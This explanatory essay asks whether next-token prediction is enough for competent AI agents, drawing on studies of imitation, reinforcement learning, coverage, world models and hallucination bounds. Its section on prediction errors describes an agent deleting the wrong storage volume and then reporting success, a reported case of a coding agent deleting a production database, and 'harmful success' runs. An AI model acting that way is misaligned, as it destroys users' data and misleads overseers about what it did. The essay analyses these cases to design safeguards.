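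However, the test used a fixed workflow called Agentless, so these models wrote repairs but didn't choose their own steps, such as whether to open another file, run a test or start again. Xiaomi's finished model, after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The difference of more than 40 points can't be attributed to post-training alone, because the procedure and possibly the set of faults also changed.

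Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to test base models on complete agent tasks, so *APTBench* cuts records of successful work into single questions. The model reads the first steps of a run, then picks the best next plan from several options or writes the next command. Kimi K2 had the highest average of the 14 base models on the software questions, at 52.6%. When it had to write the next command in a repair, it matched the recorded command 30% of the time. This scoring is somewhat harsh, since a different command that would also have worked counts as wrong.

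APTBench scores help predict which base models will become good agents. Six models with almost the same result on a general knowledge test differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training, and APTBench tracked such differences much better than the knowledge test did. But as in teacher forcing, the model always continues from someone else's successful run, so the questions don't test whether it would notice and fix its own mistakes.

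The term "base model" has also become less clear since PaLM. Xiaomi's base model was trained on code repositories, including their bug reports and change histories, and about 5% of the text in its second training stage was synthetic reasoning. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a base model with 2 billion parameters that was still trained by prediction, but its developers chose the pre-training text to produce an agent and included material about agents' work. On APTBench, it scored close to a Qwen3 base model twice its size.

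### Imitating recorded agents

Supervised fine-tuning on recordings of agents can produce a capable agent without any reinforcement learning in that stage. The best-documented case is SERA, a coding agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026). Its base model, Qwen3-32B, solved 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning with log loss on recordings alone raised this to 49.5%.

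The recordings came from GLM-4.6, a much larger model. It received a randomly chosen function from a public codebase and a vague complaint about it, and changed the code. It then described the change as a programmer would when proposing it to colleagues. In a second run, GLM-4.6 received only this description and tried to make the same change. SERA learned to predict what GLM-4.6 wrote in such runs, including its reasoning and commands.

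The table compares SERA with other agents that started from Qwen3-32B. Every agent could keep up to 32,000 tokens in view.

| Agent | Further training | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 24.4 |
| SWE-smith | Imitation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.6 |
| SkyRL-Agent | Reinforcement learning | 39.4 |
| DeepSWE | Reinforcement learning | 42.2 |
| SERA | Imitation of GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6 |
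| SERA | Imitation of GLM-4.6 | 49.5 |

Imitation beat reinforcement learning here, and Shen and colleagues estimate that it cost 26 times less to reach the same performance. But each student model had a stronger model to copy. Under the same conditions, the teachers GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.5-Air solved 60.8% and 50.5% of the tasks, more than their students did. A student did match GLM-4.5-Air after training on 8,000 recordings from the one codebase it was tested on (52.2% against 51.2%, a difference within the noise). Shen and colleagues expect that the most capable models may need reinforcement learning to improve further, because they have no stronger model to copy.

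The recipe matters as much as the principle. SWE-smith's recordings hardly helped Qwen3-32B, but they took an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, to 32.6%.

SERA is not a case of prediction alone. It started from Qwen3-32B, which is not a base model; Qin and colleagues note that the base version was never released. SERA also imitates GLM-4.6, which belongs to a family of models that its developer trained partly by reinforcement learning, so trial and error shaped some of the behaviour SERA learned.

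Many developers also keep only the recordings in which the agent succeeded. SWE-smith, for example, plants a fault in a program, has a model try to repair it, and keeps the recording only if the tests pass again. This filtering has the same effect as the retraining on winning attempts described earlier. The model is still trained with ordinary log loss, but the data was selected for success, so the resulting skill doesn't come from prediction alone.

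SERA's results make this filter look less important. Shen and colleagues trained models on recordings in which the second run had reproduced all, part or none of the first run's change. With up to 7,400 recordings, the strictness of the check made almost no difference. They suggest that a model can still learn from a failed run how to search a codebase or turn an intention into an edit. So selecting successful runs can't explain SERA's gain, but the teacher's skill can.

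Xiaomi's report allows a closer comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, but before the last stage of post-training, the model scored 67.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while a specialist version trained by reinforcement learning scored 74.2%. On a test of customer-service tasks, the two scored 75.9% and 79.6%. On a web-research test, the best specialist had used only supervised fine-tuning. Imitation therefore accounts for a large part of the finished agent's performance, but specialised versions of Xiaomi's own models wrote the examples it imitated.

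Developers now also put such recordings into pre-training. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a version trained on reasoning but not on tool use did much worse than a Qwen base model on most agent tests, after both had the same short fine-tuning. Adding recordings of tool use to the pre-training data closed much of the gap and made later reinforcement learning more stable and successful. Some of the recordings were ordinary multistep texts rewritten as tool calls, but others came from the developers' own reinforcement-learning runs, so a model called a base model can already have learned from the results of trial and error.

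Recordings by people avoid this problem, but they are expensive. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) used them to teach GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions. The best version generated many answers to each question and kept the one rated highest by a second network, which was trained on human preferences. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred these answers to those of the people who had made the recordings. GPT-3 itself was trained only by prediction, but its success depended partly on having many attempts and a second network to choose among them.

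### What many attempts can find

A base model may be able to do a task but do it rarely. Suppose it has a 1 in 200 chance of completing a task correctly. The chance of at least one correct run in 500 independent attempts is

1 − (199/200)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.92

An agent with one attempt succeeds only 0.5% of the time. The 500 attempts help only if something can recognise the correct run and the failures do no damage. A company can't reverse 499 wrong payments as easily as a mathematician can discard 499 wrong proofs.

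Reinforcement learning can make rare successes common. If training uses groups of 16 attempts, about one group in 13 contains a correct run to reinforce. If the chance of success were one in a billion, almost no group would contain one.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first giving it examples to imitate. The share of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, the model only had to solve these problems in writing, not act in an environment.

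In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. They gave models many attempts at the same problems before and after the training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. However, some of the problems that base models solved only after many attempts may have been lucky guesses, because a model can reach a short numerical answer through faulty reasoning.

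A better way of sampling can have a similar effect without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) favoured complete answers that had a high probability under the base model. Suppose a model starts along route A with probability 0.6 and then splits evenly among six answers, so each has probability 0.1. It starts along route B with probability 0.4, and B leads to a single answer. A program that picks the most likely token at each step takes route A. But if the program raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1, the answer on route B gets a probability of about 0.98.

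With this kind of sampling, the base models came close to reinforcement-trained versions on tests in mathematics, science and programming, and sometimes beat them. The method needs much more computation per answer because it tries many continuations. An agent could use it only for steps it can rehearse without carrying them out.

### The coverage principle

All these methods need the base model to give good answers some probability in the first place. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, call this coverage and study why next-token prediction tends to provide it. Let p(t) again be the probability that the source of the training data writes the text t, and q(t) the probability that the model does. Their measure is

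Cov(N) = the probability that p(t)/q(t) ≥ N

for a text t drawn from the source. With N = 500, this is the share of the source's texts that the model makes at least 500 times too rare. A low value is good, despite the name.

Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. In this method, a program generates about N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For reinforcement learning, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

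Log loss can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose model A puts 39% of its probability on nonsense, which makes every text from the source about 1.65 times too rare. Its excess loss is ln 1.65, or 0.50 per text. Model B gives 95% of the texts the right probability but makes the other 5%, which contain the solutions to some unusual fault, 1,000 times too rare. Its excess loss is 0.05 × ln 1,000, or 0.35 per text. B has the lower log loss, and it would do better in a single attempt at an ordinary task. But A still gives every solution at least 60% of its proper probability, so with 500 attempts it would find solutions that B would almost always miss.

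A low enough loss does guarantee coverage. Chen and colleagues show that

Cov(N) ≤ excess loss / (ln N − 1)

where the excess loss is that of a whole text. If this is 2 and N is 1,000, the model makes at most 34% of the texts 1,000 times too rare. But excess loss tends to grow with length. For texts ten times as long it might be 20, and then the formula gives a limit of more than 100%, which says nothing.

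Their main result is that models usually do better than this formula suggests. If training finds the candidate model with the lowest loss on the data, the coverage guarantee doesn't get worse as texts get longer. This is because a few texts with enormous losses can greatly raise the average loss without affecting most of what the model can write. For example, suppose one log in 1,000 ends with a disk failure, and a training set of 500 logs contains none. A model that copies the frequencies in the training set gives disk failures a probability of 0, so its expected loss on new logs is infinite, but its coverage is bad for only one log in 1,000.

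Chen and colleagues checked this on problems that require reasoning about graphs. The excess loss at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the problems, but coverage stayed about the same. During training, the loss could keep improving while coverage got worse. When the models had many attempts at a problem, their success followed coverage. Chen and colleagues also analysed a simplified kind of model trained in the usual way, in small steps. Its coverage did depend on length, but changing the step size removed the dependence.

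Like the earlier guarantees for log loss, the theory assumes that one of the candidate models matches the source exactly. It also assumes that the source produces successful answers to the task with reasonable probability. Prediction can preserve what is in the data, but the theory gives no reason to expect kinds of successful runs that the data doesn't contain.

This matters most for agents on long tasks. Suppose a task requires 20 decisions, and the source of the data makes each one correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. Only 0.08% of its runs are then correct. A perfect predictor of this source has ideal coverage by the definition above, but even with 500 attempts it has only a 33% chance of producing at least one correct run. With 40 decisions and the same number of attempts, the chance falls to about 0.03%. A base model may therefore handle each part of a long task quite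 well and still almost never complete the whole task.

### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Several researchers have replied that Yue and colleagues' result comes from training that was too short or tasks that were too simple. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model by reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of problems. They report that the trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

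For agents, the closest comparison is in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unchanged, after imitation of 200 ideal recordings, and after reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems. The agent answered questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", which require a second search based on the result of the first. Even the unchanged model was not a true base model, because it had already been through post-training.

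With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the unchanged model solved 77, the imitator 73 and the reinforcement-trained model 81. With a single attempt, the reinforcement-trained model solved 33.5%, slightly fewer than the unchanged model's 36.3%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement training gave the agent new capabilities but made it slightly less reliable.

The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new capabilities is weak. The reinforcement-trained model solved five questions that the unchanged one didn't, and failed one that the unchanged one solved. If the two were equally capable, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 22% of the time. A model may also be able to solve a question it failed 64 times, since a model with a 1 in 200 chance of success on each attempt would fail all of them 73% of the time. In their own analysis, Zhai and colleagues also found that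 the training mostly shifted probability towards strategies the model already had, as one would expect if reinforcement learning draws on coverage.

The difference between imitation and reinforcement learning is clearer. Nine questions could be solved only by the reinforcement-trained model and one only by the imitator, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time. A likely cause is that the ideal recordings contained no unsuccessful searches, because the researchers built them from the dataset's own notes on which paragraphs held the answer. The imitator tried only 15 different sequences of searches per question on average, compared with 40 for the unchanged model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Like the students of better-informed teachers described earlier, it had learned from examples that relied on information it didn't have. On questions that needed two unrelated searches,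 where trying few sequences does little harm, imitation helped almost as much as reinforcement learning.

*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a review, is closer to the view of Yue and colleagues. It describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached" and attributes this to the enormous number of possible actions, the rarity of rewards and models practising mainly what they already tend to do. It also covers methods meant to overcome these limits, such as rewarding a model for exploring. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of completing a 40-decision task from one in a million to one in two, it has only made an existing possibility more likely, but a user would call that a new ability.

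### An experiment that would settle the question

Current commercial agents get part of their skill from reinforcement learning, so their scores help answer this question only if developers also publish results for the same models without it, which they rarely do. Even a released base model's scores are hard to interpret if its training text includes recordings from other agents or web pages written by models trained with reinforcement learning.

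A decisive experiment would start with a base model whose training text contained no such material. One copy would train by log loss on recordings of people doing long computer tasks, including their wrong guesses and repairs, with no selection for success. Another copy would train by reinforcement learning on the same tasks with equal computation. Both would then run in the same scaffold on new tasks, with one attempt at each task and some mistakes that couldn't be undone. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with larger models and more recordings. If the first copy continued to perform as well as the second at larger scales, prediction would be enough for competent action. If its performance stopped improving well below the second copy's despite more recordings, that would be strong evidence that prediction isn't enough.

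*MidTool* (2026) uses part of this design. It starts from Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and gives some of them extra predictive training on tool use. All of them then train on 100,000 recordings of tool use, and some versions go on to reinforcement learning in 526 simulated environments. The tests include customer-service tasks in which the agent has to recover from problems. Comparing the versions with and without reinforcement learning shows what it adds. But the tool-use data is largely synthetic, so even the versions without reinforcement learning may have learned some of their skill from models that had it. Replacing the synthetic data with recordings by people would remove this doubt, but people would have to carry out and record many thousands of long tasks.

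## Is "it just predicts the next token" a good explanation of what a model can do?

Many people think no experiment is needed to settle whether prediction is enough, because the training task already gives the answer. They draw opposite conclusions from it. The dismissive argument goes:

1. A language model only computes which token is likely to come next.
2. Computing likely tokens involves no understanding of the world and no goals.
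3. Competent action requires both.
4. So a language model can't act competently, and any apparent competence is copying.

The confident argument goes:

1. Predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced the text.
2. Training on enough text leads to good predictions.
3. A model of whatever produced the text is all that competent action requires.
4. So prediction is enough, and nothing else needs explaining about the system or adding to its training.

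*The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, an essay in The New Atlantis, illustrates the dismissive view with Gary Marcus's 2023 statement that language models are "incapable of understanding due to their lack of generative world models". For the confident view, it quotes Sutskever and describes an accidental discovery from 2017. Alec Radford of OpenAI had trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that it had learned to track whether a review was happy or angry, because this improved its predictions.

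### Where an explanation should stop

The dismissive argument depends on inferring that a model lacks an ability because it just predicts the next token, and people rarely defend that inference. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this mistake the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, but it doesn't follow that a piano can't produce harmony. A simple description of a system rules out an ability only if there is evidence that no system fitting that description could have it.

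Good behaviour doesn't prove understanding either. Millière and Buckner describe a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It converses like a person, but only by looking up answers its builders stored in advance, so most philosophers would not call it intelligent. Millière and Buckner conclude that researchers have to examine what happens inside a trained model.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why anyone who wants a simpler description of a language model should stop at tokens, when they could equally say that it only multiplies numbers. (This Downes is a philosopher of science, not the Stephen Downes mentioned earlier.) They compare the token description to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves, even though this disrupts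 the genome they belong to. To explain these cases, biologists also have to consider selection on whole genomes. Similarly, a language model assembles an answer token by token, but its choice of each token depends on relations it has learned among many tokens.

One example is a pair of systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball system gives poor instructions for whisking an egg. Differences in training data explain which subjects each system covers, but not how it will handle a question unlike any in its data.

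Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started adapting it for play. Language models likewise become more than predictors when developers train them to answer questions. This argument doesn't apply to base models, so it can't show what prediction alone achieves.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that "it just predicts the next token" confuses the process that shaped a system with how the system works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and according to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting what the senses will register next. But someone adding two numbers thinks about carrying the one, not about reproducing or predicting sensations. Similarly, training a network to predict tokens may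 produce one that does ordinary arithmetic.

This comparison shows that a system trained to predict could reason, but it doesn't show that any language model does. It is also weaker evidence about action than about arithmetic, because people act on the world from birth and experience the results.

### The octopus and the parrot

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object that people who call a model "just" a predictor often don't specify what ability it lacks. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did specify one in a 2020 paper. They argued that meaning connects language to things outside it, and that a system trained only on language can't learn this connection. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the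 islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that calling a model a stochastic parrot differs from saying that it only predicts tokens, because a predictor could in principle use meanings. Bender still held her view in 2025, when she and the sociologist Alex Hanna described language models in *The AI Con* as machines that extrude text, to which readers then give meaning.

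If Bender and Koller are right, an agent will do well when its training data contains a similar case, and fail when a new situation requires knowing what the words refer to. But many agents have information that the octopus lacked. Bender and Koller also argued that a model trained on Java programs without their inputs and outputs can't learn what running a program does. Text on the web, however, includes logs of commands and the computer's responses, and an agent receives the responses to its own commands. Their argument is therefore stronger against a robot that has only read about objects than against an agent whose whole task consists of text.

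*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that language models learn the simplified picture of the world that people use and write down, not the world itself. On this view, the octopus could give useful advice about bears if enough islanders had discussed them, but it would repeat the islanders' mistakes.

### A game board learned from lists of moves

Experiments can test one part of this dispute, whether a network can learn the structure of something from text alone. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used Othello, a game on a 64-square board in which one move can flip many of the opponent's discs. The researchers trained a small GPT model to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or the rules. After training, its predictions were almost always legal moves.

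The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to determine what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was highly accurate. When they altered this activity to represent a different board, the model in some situations chose moves that suited that board.

At first, only a fairly complex probe succeeded, so the probe might have worked out the board for itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answers this objection. It showed that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With those categories, a very simple probe could read the board, and adding or subtracting vectors in the network changed the model's moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later reported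 similar board layouts in seven language models trained on the game.

These results refute the general claim that a predictor learns only which words tend to occur together. Bender and Koller could still accept the results, because nothing links the network's board to a physical one. But the network needs only the structure of the game to name a legal move, and many tasks on a computer are similar.

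### Counting characters to the end of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had learned for predicting where lines break in text with a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. In one example, lines are at most about 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so a line break should come first.

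The network adds up the lengths of the tokens, estimates the space left on the line and compares it with the length of the next word. It represents the character count as a position along a curve in six dimensions, far fewer than it would need if each possible count had its own dimension. Replacing the count with another changed where the model broke the line. Removing the count made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

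The researchers could also cause errors by inserting the symbols "@@" into ordinary prose. In records of code changes, these symbols mark a place from which it can make sense to start counting. When they appeared in prose, parts of the network that normally draw on the previous line break also drew on the "@@", and the model stopped predicting the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Explaining the error requires knowing both what the training text contained and how the network counts.

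Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, but its ability to predict line breaks probably came from next-token prediction. Line breaks are common in pre-training text, and Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can predict them.

### Taxi directions and the map behind them

The confident argument assumes that good prediction guarantees a good internal model, which is a stronger claim than that some internal models exist. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this stronger claim for worlds with a finite number of situations and fixed rules. If a model allows exactly the possible next steps in every situation, it can produce exactly the possible complete sequences.

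Almost perfect prediction guarantees much less than perfect prediction. In one of the paper's examples, players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that has no information about the board and always gives every column the same probability still makes only legal predictions in more than 99% of positions, because usually no column is full.

For a more realistic test, they trained models on directions for rides between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each ride listed its start and destination, followed by moves such as "north" or "southeast". Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with random legal ones, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%, and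 when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

The model trained on random walks still completed 97% of rides when half its moves were replaced. But the researchers reconstructed a map from its rides and found impossible streets, some crossing above others. They concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent too.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of the intersections tested, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the network's activity that the taxi was there. They also changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then made the correct final move in more than half of the trials. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. Without this "compass", it still made legal moves but had great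 trouble reaching distant places.

The errors occurred mainly because the network lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and on long rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens when the taxi is far from its destination. The signal for another intersection can then become the strongest and lead to an illegal move. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

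For the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with the same reliability. Vafa and colleagues had identified the current intersection in over 90% of test positions, but they averaged over all positions and did not require each intersection to meet a standard. So a model trained only on efficient routes can predict nearly every turn correctly and still have a poor map.

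That counts against the confident argument, and it matters for agents. Since experts make few mistakes, recordings of their work resemble the shortest routes. A model trained on such recordings may perform very well until something unexpected happens. The random walks were useful because they also covered inefficient routes through the city.

### Errors that follow the probability of the text

Being trained to predict the next token helps explain some of a model's errors. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even in tasks with a single right answer. They found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding rule was the same.

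A predictor can make this kind of error by combining uncertain evidence with what is common in text. Suppose a network's decoding favours the right answer by 20 to 1 over a familiar alternative that is 100 times as common in text. Combining these ratios gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. This method is sensible for predicting ordinary text, where the familiar answer is usually right, but it would be harmful for an agent that has to copy an unusual file name exactly.

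In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate and needed less written reasoning with likely text than with unlikely text. Later reasoning models may show less of this effect.

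### Is predicting text a goal?

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejected the confident argument's implication that developers can keep making agents more competent just by adding text and computing power. He argued that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because the predictions change nothing in the world, including which tokens arrive. He also said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen, and that without a goal, no action can be judged better or worse than another.

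When a model is trained with log loss, its predictions don't change what comes next, but when it runs as an agent, they do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that in a loop with tools, next-token prediction can serve as a policy, a rule for choosing actions. It cites GeneGPT, which connected an OpenAI model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. That comparison shows the value of looking things up more than the ability to pursue a goal.

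Text records outcomes as well as opinions. A server log shows what a command did, so a model trained on logs learns to predict some events. But as we saw in the examples of the prize and the frog, predicting what followed an expert's action isn't always the same as predicting what will follow the model's own.

Patel replied to Sutton that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, which reinforcement learning can then improve. Sutton answered that prior knowledge has to be knowledge of something true, and that nothing counts as true without a goal to test it against. Patel's reply is more convincing for existing systems, because reinforcement learning works far better when the base model sometimes succeeds. But Patel is also conceding that something has to be added to prediction. If Sutton is right, an agent trained only by prediction will do what the people in its data would have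 done next. A bad result can change its later actions within the same run, but it doesn't change the network itself.

### Would an agent need a separate world model?

Besides his argument about compounding errors, LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He proposes an agent with a world model, which takes the present situation and a possible action and predicts the resulting situation. He wants such models to learn largely from video and to predict abstract features instead of every detail. The agent tries different sequences of actions in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. On the nearly full server, it could compare compressing the logs immediately with moving them first, and reject immediate compression because the disk would run out of space.

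If he is right, an agent trained on text can imitate plans but can't reliably judge actions that nobody in its data tried. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner tested a simple case of this in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025). STRIPS is a planning notation that lists the facts an action requires and the facts it makes true or false. The researchers trained networks on sequences of actions without showing them any of these facts. They then extracted STRIPS models from the trained networks, and an ordinary planning program could use those models to solve problems with new starting points and goals.

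So next-token prediction can produce a world model good enough for planning, at least in small worlds with exact rules. But a separate program searched for the plan, much as in LeCun's design. The training data also included sequences with impossible actions, labelled as such, which recordings of skilled work seldom contain. Networks with the usual attention mechanism, which selects the earlier tokens to use, failed on sequences longer than those in their training data.

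*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a method closer to LeCun's proposal, which trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small taxi models of the same size, both trained on random walks, one with this added objective and one without. They could read off the next intersection correctly for 94.8% of the moves tested with the objective and 81.9% without it. Success on rides with forced detours hardly changed, at 78.5% with it and 77.5% without. In this case, the data made a far greater difference than the training objective.

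## How does a wrong prediction become an event in the world?

A language model produces only text, so a wrong prediction harms nobody until a program or a person acts on it. The text can be a payment order or a command that deletes a disk. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research containing invented court cases that they believed were real.

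### Seven stages from a prediction to a loss

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete an expired test server's storage volume, a block of disk space rented from a cloud provider. The tool call must include the volume's number. The agent hasn't listed the volumes, and the model writes 4821, which looks like the other numbers in the log. But volume 4821 holds the customer database.

The mistake starts at prediction. The model may have given 4821 a probability of only 0.1, but the finished tool call contains the number without the probability, so the software that receives it can't distinguish a guess from a fact. The barrier at this stage is a lookup, which a scaffold can enforce by rejecting any identifier that hasn't appeared in the output of an earlier tool call. This stops invented numbers, but the model can still copy a real number from the wrong line.

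The scaffold then parses the text into the tool's name and its arguments. A format check rejects a missing argument, or letters where there should be digits, but it accepts 4821. If the company has 3,000 volumes with four-digit numbers, a random four-digit number belongs to a real volume 30% of the time. Adding two check digits, calculated from the first four, would reduce this to 0.3% for random six-digit numbers, so almost all of them would only produce an error message.

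The cloud provider then checks whether the agent has permission. If the agent's credentials cover only test servers, the provider refuses to delete the database. Limited credentials are a strong barrier because they work even if nobody notices the mistake. But they don't stop the agent from deleting the wrong test server, and they may allow more than their owner thinks. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that credentials at the software company PocketOS allowed more than their owner thought before a coding agent deleted a database there.

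Before deleting anything, the program can ask a person to confirm. The person will probably refuse if the request shows "customer database, in use" beside the number. If it shows only the number, they can't spot the error, and after a hundred harmless requests they may approve the next one without reading it.

After execution, the error can spread to other systems. A second copy of the database may repeat the deletion, and billing software that finds no record of a payment may cancel the customer's account. A delay before deletion becomes permanent limits the damage. If the provider keeps deleted volumes for three days, the company can still recover the data if someone notices in time. But the delay can't undo an email the billing software has already sent or a movement a robot has already made.

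The error is hard to detect because the provider replies "volume deleted", as the model would have predicted after a correct call. The agent therefore reports success. An independent check can catch the error, such as an alarm that sounds when the customer database stops responding. Alarms catch sudden failures better than slow ones, such as a few wrong entries in a table. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, calls a run a "harmful success" if it completes the user's task but also does unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The completed task may reassure users, so they don't look for the damage.

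To recover its data, the company needs a separate backup that the agent can't access with its credentials. With such a backup, it loses only the data added since the last copy. A backup can't recover money that has left the company or withdraw a message that people have acted on. If nobody notices a wrong entry for months, the backups will contain it too.

Several barriers together can be very effective, but only if they fail for different reasons. If three barriers each independently miss one error in ten, one in 1,000 gets through. But if the alarm, the final report and the person who confirms the call all rely on the model's description of what it is deleting, they may all miss the same error.

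### Why a good predictor still invents facts

We should expect even a very good predictor to produce some wrong arguments. Kalai and Vempala proved this for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is the sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Such sentences are common enough that a good predictor must give them some probability, but almost every one that a model makes up will be false.

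Suppose the training text contains a million statements about people's lunches, and half of them appear only once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of statements that appear once is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be new. So about half of future statements about lunches will be new. A model whose probabilities match reality must give about half of its probability to statements that aren't in its training text. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods.

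The bound makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99%,

H ≥ F₁ − M − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here H is the share of the model's statements that are false, F₁ is the share of training statements that appear exactly once, and n is the number of training statements. M measures miscalibration. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound for the lunches is 0.50 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

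The training text in this proof contains no errors, but the model still produces falsehoods because the text is incomplete. A model that matched the true probabilities exactly would never write a falsehood, but it would need far more text than anyone has. The proof also doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time, since the losses on single tokens add up to the loss on the whole text.

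For some kinds of facts, the 2023 bound is too weak to be useful. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is usually below zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, improved on this by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. They turn a language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The judge is tested on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. If it is wrong in a share J of the cases, then

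share of errors the model writes ≥ 2J − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid answers and δ is again a measure of miscalibration.

If a person's birthday isn't in the training text, the best a model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and J is 1/2. V, the number of valid answers, is 2 because "I don't know" is also valid. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.5% when the model answers. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

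The same paper extends the result about facts that appear only once to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of 100 million birthday statements in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With more text, this minimum approaches 20%.

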